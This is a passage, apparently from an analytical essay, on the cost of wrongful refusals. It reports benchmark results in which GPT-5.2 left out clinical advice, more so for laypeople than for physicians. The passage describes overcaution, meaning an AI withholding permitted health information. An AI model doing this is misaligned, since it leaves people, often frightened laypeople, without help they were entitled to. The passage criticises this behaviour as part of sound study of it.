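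A wrongful refusal can also be serious. Someone refused a recipe can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but someone asking about a double dose of blood pressure tablets may lose time that matters. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of the harm done when models leave out clinical advice, gives an empty answer a score of 4. Excluding empty answers, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.94 for laypeople and 0.53 for physicians, so laypeople got less complete answers even though they are less able to fill the gaps themselves. Frightened users asking about their health are often in the same position, so $C$ may be well above average for emotional messages.
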